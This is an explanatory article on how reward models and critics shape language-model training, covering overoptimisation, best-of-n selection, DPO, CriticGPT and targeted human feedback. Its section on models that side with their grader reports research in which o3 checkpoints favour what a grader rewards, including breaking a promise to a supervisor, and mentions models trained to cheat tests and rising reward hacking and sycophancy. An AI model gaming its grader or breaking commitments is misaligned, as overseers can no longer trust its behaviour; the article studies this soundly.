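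Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain a fall in true quality. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting high scores then selects partly for luck, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of true quality on average, but true quality still keeps rising. A fall requires something else, such as large errors concentrated in particular kinds of output that training then favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model can also be wrong without doing harm, for example by overrating every output equally. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the errors relate to the outputs that optimisation favours.

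Gao and colleagues' finding about the anchor is less encouraging. In their runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the SFT model. A policy that stopped at a given distance because of a KL penalty was no better than one that had passed through the same distance without a penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to their training settings, but it fits the formula above, in which the anchor discounts the critic's scores at a fixed rate, whether or not they are correct.

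How early to stop depends on how much the critic has learned. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the permitted divergence in nats. They proved this for a simplified setting, then tested it with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ fitted the results closely, even when they added so much noise that a third of the labels flipped.

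The permitted distance should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The logarithm of 64,832 is about 11, so by this rule the Reddit comparisons would support a distance of very roughly 11 nats. The main runs went to 14 and 18, and the policy with the gymnastics summary went to 250. The estimate ignores constants, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more divergence than picking the best of several samples to achieve the same gain. Still, it puts the successful runs near the limit and the garbled one far beyond it. More data would help only slowly, because doubling the permitted distance requires squaring the number of comparisons.

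Methods that skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons run into the same limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fit these methods' results well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

A more accurate critic may help less than its test scores suggest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that judges that reason before grading consistently beat judges that grade immediately on held-out comparisons, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when policies were trained against them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* found that when developers retrain the reward model in rounds, restarting from the original policy each time is the most robust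 approach, though it leaves less freedom to optimise.

Distance from the anchor can also be a poor warning sign. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), after a legal-reasoning model was trained against a proxy reward, its answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy on a smaller test set had already dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps, while the logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so anyone monitoring it would have seen almost no sign of trouble. That figure may be an average per token, which would make it hard to compare with the Reddit distances.

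### Models that side with their grader

The gymnastics policy had drifted towards text that happened to score well, probably without any representation of the reward model. A more capable model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and then producing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking, and counts any process that scores outputs, including a reward model, as a grader. In one of its examples, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

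Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook passages in which graders reward one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy read the reverse. For a style $f$, they measured

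$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f, \text{ users don't}) - \text{rate}_f(\text{users want } f, \text{ grader doesn't}).$$

If the first copy writes in style $f$ 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The grader's and users' preferences must conflict, because a model that has only read that graders like a style might adopt it assuming that users like it too.

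The team applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the other side was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports more mixed results for individual tests. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a test about keeping promises, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on two others.

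The promise test had higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

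The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% alone is not evidence of reward-seeking. Telling it that the grader rewarded finishing had little effect, but it became honest when told that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that the leadership preferred a finished task. The evidence for reward-seeking is how much its behaviour changed with what it was told the grader rewarded.

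Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python problems, it identified all three correctly. On three other tests, it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader, which they attribute to weak training. Further support came from two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had separately trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

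People could see the damage in the Reddit policies' summaries, and labelling more of those summaries would have helped to correct the reward model. Reward-seeking may survive that kind of correction. Once the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves that way and earns full reward, so training provides no signal against the reward-seeking. The reward-seeking would show only where the grader is absent or mistaken.

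## WebGPT and Llama: replacing written answers with the critic's pick

The reward models for Reddit summaries steered training by scoring each new summary. A simpler way to use a reward model is rejection sampling, or best-of-n, in which the policy generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. They can show that answer to the user, in which case its reward model score determines the final text, or use it as an SFT target in place of a demonstration.

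### WebGPT: the best of 64 answers

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model used text commands to search, follow links and quote passages, then wrote an answer that cited those passages. Contractors supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of browsing and then answering. They also compared about 21,500 pairs of model answers, and about 16,000 of these comparisons were used to train the reward model.

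When a reward model picked the best of 64 answers from the imitation model, people preferred its pick to a single answer from the imitation model 68% of the time. After reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model, people preferred the trained model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. In Bradley-Terry terms, these are advantages of 0.75 and 0.32 points.

The best-of-64 answers also beat the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. This comparison is fairer than the one with the Reddit posters, because the demonstrators and the people who compared answers had very similar instructions. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly across these results, a single answer from the imitation model would have beaten a demonstrator's only about 37% of the time. The best-of-64 answers' advantage over the demonstrators' would then come entirely from the reward model's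 choices.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection did better than reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 uses more computation per question. The web is also unpredictable, so a policy with one attempt has to commit to a search before its results are available, while best-of-64 can visit many more pages and choose an answer afterward. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning, which selection does not.

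Their remaining reason is that the reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation models and best-of-n, so it was probably more reliable on that kind of text than on whatever reinforcement learning produced. Best-of-64 also stays close to the imitation model, with a KL divergence of at most $\log 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2 nats, compared with 14 and 18 in the main Reddit runs. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike and leaves less variety to select from.

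Part of a critic's apparent advantage can come from comparing it with a badly tuned imitation model. Nakano and colleagues closed much of the original gap between imitation and reinforcement learning just by adjusting the number of training passes and the randomness of sampling.

### Llama 2: why Meta stopped collecting written answers

Best-of-64 takes a lot of compute to run, because the model has to write 64 answers to every question. Fine-tuning the model on the answers the critic picks moves that compute into training. Meta did this with the chat version of its open-weight Llama 2 models.

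*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes starting with public collections of example answers, then setting aside millions of them in favour of a smaller set written by paid annotators, which gave notably better results. The team stopped collecting these at 27,540. They had examined 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators', so they moved annotators from writing answers to comparing them and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

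The team checked 180 examples itself and reported no win rate, so the check is weak evidence that the model wrote as well as people did. But it was enough to decide how to spend annotators' time, because that decision only required knowing that another written answer would often be no better than what the model already produced.

Touvron and colleagues also argue more generally that a model trained to imitate annotators learns their worst answers along with their best. The Reddit models did the same. They expect people to be more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them, and to be able to judge writing they couldn't have produced, just as people who can't paint can still criticise a painting. They add that an imitating model can't write better than the best annotators. This is probably too strong because, as Nakano and colleagues point out, an imitator could outperform its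 demonstrators by being less erratic.

Each round of rejection sampling worked as follows:

1. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote several answers to each prompt.
2. The best available reward model scored them, and the team kept the top answer.
3. The team fine-tuned the model on the kept answers with much the same procedure as for written demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues call each one the "new gold standard" for its prompt.
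4. Annotators compared answers from the latest models, and the reward model trained on the new comparisons.

The smaller models learned from the 70-billion-parameter model's highest-scoring answers. The team used only rejection sampling up to the fourth version, then added reinforcement learning with PPO.

If a policy answers a certain kind of question well 20% of the time, at least one of ten samples will be good 89% of the time. A reward model that always recognised a good answer would raise the share of good targets to 89%, while one that chose at random would leave it at 20%. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model was somewhere in between. It agreed with annotators on 63% of held-out pairs overall, 81% where they had called one answer significantly better, and 55% where they saw almost no difference. The "gold standard" it picked was therefore often wrong when answers were nearly equal, but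 a mistake matters little in those cases.

The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems. Up to then, each version had learned only from the previous version's samples, and the team fixed the problem by adding the best samples from all earlier rounds. Touvron and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but a likely one is that a skill fades when few of a round's winning answers display it, because the next round can only choose from what the weakened model writes. A fixed set of written demonstrations would keep the same examples of the skill from round to round.

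The finished 70-billion-parameter model was about level with the ChatGPT of the time. Human raters preferred its answers on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% a tie. That result reflects the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much came from having annotators compare answers instead of writing them.

### Llama 3: corrections that rank above the winner

The winner of a comparison can still be wrong. Suppose two models scale a recipe from four people to six and both leave the salt unchanged. The annotator can choose the clearer answer, but the reward model then learns from a winning answer that has the wrong amount of salt.

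*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's annotators compared answers from two different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and could then improve it by editing the text themselves or telling the model what to fix. Meta trained the reward model to rank the edited answer above the chosen one, and the chosen one above the rejected one.

The annotator selected the "chosen" answer here. Later, the latest model generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the one the reward model scored highest became an SFT target. Human corrections therefore affected which answers the policy imitated mainly through the reward model's scores. Meta added only small amounts of human-curated text to the SFT data directly, and repeated the process for six rounds. The recipe included no online reinforcement learning, so the reward model "only filters", as RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training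 Recipe Survey* puts it.

In early rounds, the filter let too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies into the mostly model-written data, so the team wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. The team also graded examples with two critics: the reward model, whose top quarter of scores counted as high quality, and a Llama model used as a judge. The two often disagreed. Meta kept any example that either critic approved, because this caught the most good examples in an internal test, but it also lets in examples that only one critic overrated.

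### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

After SFT, each round of Llama 3 training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the shared term. Let $g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability during this stage. The loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is then

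$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big).$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose both are single words, each with a probability of 10%, and $\beta$ is 0.1, as in Llama 3. If training cuts the preferred word to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.58, although the model now gives the preferred word half as often. The 14.5 percentage points that the two words lost have gone to words that nobody compared.

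Meta therefore added the SFT loss on the preferred answer, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.2:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x).$$

In the example, the extra term rises from 0.46 to 0.60, so the change now raises the total loss from 1.15 to 1.18 instead of lowering it. For longer answers, the term usually has to be divided by the answer's length. The term treats the preferred answer as a demonstration, even though a model wrote it. Meta reports that adding the term stabilised training and kept the format of answers intact.

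The lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained one model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" became more likely. They argue that the update pushes the model along the difference between the two words' internal representations. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, the shared part largely cancels, and the remainder can point towards the opposite answer.

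The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations prevented the drop more effectively than adding an SFT term. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers became much less likely on test prompts too.

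The best evidence for the extra term comes from school mathematics. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model write 30 solutions to each problem, and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. After one round, the model trained with the extra term solved 73.1% of test problems, compared with 61.8% for the model trained with DPO alone. Without the term, the correct solutions became less likely during training.

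A verifier chose the winners in that experiment, so it is weak evidence about learned critics. But it does compare imitation targets directly. SFT on human-written solutions reached 63.5%, and SFT on the chosen solutions, largely the model's own, reached 65.2%. Pang and colleagues still added a human solution to each problem's set of winners, because the model sometimes failed in all 30 attempts.

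*Rethinking DPO* (2025) shows that an extra SFT term large enough to fully correct DPO comes to dominate the updates and increases the risk of overfitting. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO's weight on the preferred answer starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair, while the SFT term's weight stays fixed. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) instead changes the formula for the penalty on moving away from the reference model. In tests, this reduced the problem that the SFT term is meant to correct. Developers still use the SFT term because it is simpler, and *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) found that adding it reduced a model's sycophancy more than plain DPO did.

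### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Meta reduced the role of demonstrations further in Llama 4, released in April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in *llama 4*, describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. According to *Bluesky Thread* (2025), Meta kept SFT and DPO light because they could restrict exploration during reinforcement learning, which hurt reasoning, coding and mathematics in particular. Meta also had Llama models judge its SFT data and removed more than half of it as too easy, so it selected demonstrations by difficulty rather than quality.

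*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, goes further in its stage for open-ended questions. It takes prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons but doesn't train on the accompanying answers or human verdicts. Instead, the policy generates its own answers, and a publicly available reward model scores them, with a penalty for length. Human judgement influences this stage only through whatever comparisons shaped the reward model.

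Other developers keep SFT but train on model output that has passed a check. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful outputs from early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. *WEFT* (2026), a recipe for models that use software tools, has a teacher model carry out a chain of tasks, and a verifier checks each one. If a task fails, the program restores the state from before that task and repeats only that task. If a chain has five tasks and the teacher succeeds at each 80% of the time, sampling whole chains would produce a usable one only 33% of the time. Allowing two retries per task would raise that to 96%.

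The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for its V4 series with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, then merged them by distillation. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek used a reward model that writes out its evaluation, according to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026).

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a set of open models, reports that rejection sampling brought minimal gains for the computation it required. Lambert notes that developers have published little about how they choose prompts and reward models for this method, so it is hard to tell why it works in some pipelines and not in others.

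### Is judging really easier than writing?

Touvron and colleagues' argument is about people, and applying it to models raises a puzzle. A reward model learns about preferences only from the comparisons. It can lose some of the information in them, but neither it nor new text from the policy can add information about preferences. Training on the reward model's scores should therefore be no better than training the policy directly on the comparisons, as DPO does.

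In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, under ideal conditions, online training, in which a reward model scores the policy's new answers, is no better than offline training, which uses only the collected comparisons. Both produce the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the possible reward models correspond one-to-one to the possible policies. The best-fitting reward model then corresponds to the best-fitting policy, and reinforcement learning recovers that policy. With an anchor, the network must also be able to represent the best policies. For demonstrations, they prove that training a policy to prefer each demonstration to its own sample makes, in one version of the method, the same average update as SFT.

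In practice, online training worked better. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models on the Reddit summaries, using the same starting model, comparisons and DPO loss for both routes. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest became a new pair. As judged by GPT-4o, the online models' win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether they used all the comparisons or only a fraction.

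Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that new samples helped by making optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, which counts against the idea that reward models gain more than policies from varied training text. The anchor can't explain the whole gap, since both routes used the same kind. Reward models ranked unfamiliar text better than policies used as scorers did, but they also did better on familiar text, which needed explaining too.

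The explanation that survived is that a rule for recognising a good summary is simpler than a procedure for writing one, so a network can learn the rule from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as a reward model of the same size as the policy.

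The explanation also predicts that the advantage will vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this. When the models had to write two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. When quality was measured by ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that also accounts for word order, online training brought no improvement. Both tests used small models and a single dataset, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

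### When the argument fails

The ROUGE-L result applies well beyond summaries. A critic has to know a particular reference to score overlap with it, and if it knows the reference, it could write the summary itself. Simple factual questions are similar, since someone who doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't pick the right year from five candidates.

WebGPT's citations were meant to get around this problem, because checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than checking the claim unaided. But Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for citing whatever evaluators find convincing, even if the sources don't fairly represent the evidence.

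More data should also weaken the argument. If Swamy and colleagues' explanation is right, a policy with unlimited comparisons could learn everything directly, and the reward model would add nothing. They saw no sign of this with the full Reddit dataset, so most tasks would probably need far more data to reach that point.

A rule that is easy to learn may also be wrong. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) took models with various kinds of bad behaviour and tested SFT on a public reward model's choices. The training suppressed some kinds but systematically increased sycophancy. Reward hacking declined in 13 of 20 runs, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

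Finally, a critic can only choose from what the policy writes. If a policy produces a certain kind of answer once in a thousand attempts, a set of 64 samples will include one only 6% of the time. GPT-3 could not produce browser commands in WebGPT's format without further training, so Nakano and colleagues needed demonstrations before there was any browsing for the reward model to score.

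## CriticGPT: a critic disputes training answers that people had rated flawless

A reward model gives a number without reasons, so an annotator who approved an answer can't check why its score is low. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write out its objections, and left the decision to a person.

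Each critique quotes passages from an answer and comments on them. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should open only files inside the folder "/safedir". The code checked that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass. The same critique faulted the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else.

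### How OpenAI trained the critic

Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors planted on purpose:

1. A contractor takes code written by a model, inserts a subtle bug, and describes it as a code reviewer would. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description of the bug.
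3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The contractor's description, which McAleese and colleagues call the "gold critique", served as a reference in the rankings. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, but they sometimes judged a model's critique more helpful than their own.

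The planted bug gives the contractor at least one thing a good critique must mention. Without a known bug to look for, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors, and over 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use because the critic had trained mainly on planted bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but they made fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the library that the code used.

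### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues then ran the critic on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. Contractors found hundreds of errors this way, agreeing in 24% of reviews that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

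A model almost certainly wrote the disputed answers. The paper doesn't state this outright, but it calls them "completions", and almost all of its data came from the pipeline in which OpenAI's contractors rate model output. The critic was therefore disputing a person's rating of an answer, not an answer a person had written. Such an answer becomes a demonstration if developers use it as an SFT target, as Meta did with the answers its reward model selected.

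The 24% applies only to answers that the critic flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, so the two percentages don't show that the critic found four times as many errors. McAleese and colleagues don't report the share it flagged. If it flagged a quarter of the answers, it found errors in 6% of the whole set, the same share as the second contractors, but with a quarter of the reviews. If it flagged every answer, it found four times as many. Some reviewers may also have lowered a rating because the critique was persuasive. Showing reviewers critiques that described made-up problems would have measured that effect.

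### Invented bugs

CriticGPT raised trivial complaints and described non-existent bugs far more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT did. It also did this with human-written code, and McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that at least one of its comments on a person's encryption program was wrong.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. To control this, the team generated 28 candidate critiques per answer and kept the one with the highest value of

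$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ sets how much each extra passage is worth. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

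Human help improved the trade-off between thoroughness and invented bugs. Contractors started with the critic's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the critic's alone and had fewer invented bugs. They were also much more thorough than those of unaided contractors, who still invented the fewest bugs. But raters didn't clearly prefer the joint critiques to the critic's own. They preferred the joint critiques to unaided contractors' 60% of the time, and the critic's to unaided contractors' 63% of the time.

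In the most direct test of whether critiques improve human judgement, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because they had sampled the model many times to get a correct solution but gave the critic only one attempt. They did not train a policy on the corrected ratings, so the paper does not show whether catching these errors produces a better model.

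Other evidence suggests that critics' advantage over people varied by subject. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. On some tasks, experts were better at finding the flaw than the best models of the time. The notes make it possible to tell when a critic rejects a wrong solution for the wrong reason, which a count of correct verdicts would miss.

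### A score for conflict

CriticGPT had to write a critique of each answer before anybody knew whether a person should look at that answer. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reward model's score for an answer and the probability that the SFT model assigns to it, which take less compute than a critique. The probability stands in for the demonstrations because SFT made text like them more probable.

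The two numbers have different scales, so Liu and colleagues sample several answers to the same prompt and standardise both. For an answer $y$, the conflict score is

$$\text{conflict}(x,y) = \left| \frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi} \right|,$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the sample, and $\mu_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are those of the log-probabilities. Suppose the rewards average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the log-probabilities average −60 with a standard deviation of 10. An answer with a reward of 2.2 and a log-probability of −72 is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first measure and 1.2 below on the second, so its conflict score is 2.7. If its log-probability were −45, it would be 1.5 above average on both and score zero.

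The conflict score uses log-probability because of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If the anchor gave every answer the same probability, the best policy's log-probability would be $r/\beta$ minus a constant. Standardising removes both $\beta$ and the constant, so a policy that already matched the reward model would have a conflict score of zero for every answer.

One weakness of the conflict score is that a long answer the reward model scores highly could get a high conflict score merely for being long. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers usually have lower values.

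### Which side was wrong

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on safety by giving the two models different gaps in their knowledge. They fine-tuned the policy on seven categories of harm and trained a smaller reward model on eight, with one category in common. The published examples of conflict fall into four types:

| Policy's probability | Reward | The answer | Liu and colleagues' term |
|---|---|---|---|
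| Low | High | Safe, and the reward model recognises this | Complementary knowledge |
| High | Low | Harmful, in a category only the reward model has seen | Complementary knowledge |
| Low | High | Harmful, in a category neither model has seen | Shared ignorance |
| High | Low | Harmless, in a category neither model has seen | Shared ignorance |

Training against the reward model improves the policy when the reward model is right (complementary knowledge) and makes it worse when the reward model is wrong (shared ignorance). In one example of shared ignorance, an answer gave practical advice on hiding pollution, and the reward model scored it as safe because it had not been trained on that category. The conflict score can be equally high in both cases, so Liu and colleagues send all high-conflict cases for outside feedback.

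Their algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and compares the two models' rankings of them. Across all pairs of answers, it subtracts the share ranked in opposite orders from the share ranked in the same order. With eight answers there are 28 pairs, so 10 in the same order and 18 reversed give −0.29. If the result is low enough, the algorithm computes the average conflict score and selects the prompt if that average exceeds a threshold. If more prompts qualify than the budget allows, it keeps those with the highest averages. The reward model trains on the new feedback, PPO trains the policy against the improved reward model, and the process can repeat.

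If $\rho$ is the correlation between rewards and log-probabilities for a prompt, the average squared conflict score is $2 - 2\rho$. The average score can therefore exceed 1.6, the highest threshold in the safety test, only if $\rho$ is below −0.28. At that threshold, the algorithm selects prompts where the reward model tends to give higher rewards to outputs that are less likely under the policy, and excludes prompts where rewards and log-probabilities are merely uncorrelated.

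The table gives results at the thresholds that worked best, as scored by a stronger reward model that also supplied the feedback:

| Training | Safety (lower is safer) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with the original reward model | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| Feedback on random answers | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| Feedback on the same number of high-conflict answers | −2.90 | 3.36 |

Feedback from GPT-4o produced similar results, so the advantage doesn't depend on the same model giving the feedback and grading the outcome. But no people took part. The experiment shows that feedback from a stronger model on conflicts helps a weak reward model, which is an easier problem than settling cases that strong models get wrong.

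Liu and colleagues also report that raising the threshold improved results even though it left fewer answers for feedback. They credit better targeting, but the random selections, which shrank to match, improved as well. On safety, the random result improved from 2.27 at the lowest threshold to −0.64 at the highest, so something other than targeting must explain that part of the gain. Comparing high-conflict answers with random selections at the same threshold is a fairer test, and the high-conflict answers did better every time.

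### Sending only the hard comparisons to people

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement between a reward model and its own training labels. They had GPT-4o label every comparison, then trained a reward model on those labels. The gap for each comparison is the reward model's score for the labelled winner minus its score for the loser. If GPT-4o picked A but the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.1, the gap is −0.9.

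A reward model can contradict a label it was trained on because it has to fit all the labels at once. If GPT-4o usually prefers accurate summaries but mislabels a few pairs, the reward model learns mostly from the correct labels and gives the mislabeled pairs a low or negative gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected summaries. Xu and colleagues flip the labels with the most negative gaps without human review, then send the labels with the next lowest gaps to people. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times to give them more weight, and on the machine labels that had large positive gaps.

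On chatbot conversations, human labels for 6% of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Policies trained with DPO on the resulting labels did slightly better against the SFT model than policies trained on human labels alone, with win rates of 58.1% and 62.3% compared with 55.7% and 60.2%, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues think this is because their method discards some of the noise in human labels.

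The method needed the human labels. In a smaller test on the conversations, accuracy was 75.7% after five rounds without human labels, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Disagreement revealed many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but the reward model couldn't correct them by itself.

This approach finds scattered mistakes much better than consistent ones. If GPT-4o always favoured polished prose over plain prose, the reward model would learn the same preference and agree with the wrong labels, so no person would see them. Liu and colleagues' method can also miss shared errors, because there is no conflict when the policy gives a high probability to an answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the confident labels, under 0.1% of the data, mainly to make sure that GPT-4o has understood the task. Finding subtler shared errors would require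 a larger random sample of undisputed cases.

### When the person may be wrong

Asking a person to settle disputes helps only if that person is right more often than the source that would otherwise prevail. If a critic is right in 70% of its disputes with the existing labels and a reviewer is right in 62% of them, following the reviewer produces worse data than following the critic.

Research proposals are hard for human reviewers to judge because nobody can run a program to see which of two is better. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. After it, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements made with strong confidence.

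If there is a right answer and each researcher independently finds it with probability $q$, two researchers agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. An agreement rate of 53% therefore corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.62, and a majority vote of three such researchers would be right about 68% of the time. But voting helps only with some kinds of error. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal, which a second reader can often correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how widely a technique would work. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and there may be no right answer in those cases.

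For the benchmark, they kept 92 pairs where a highly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%. The other models were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though those two were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

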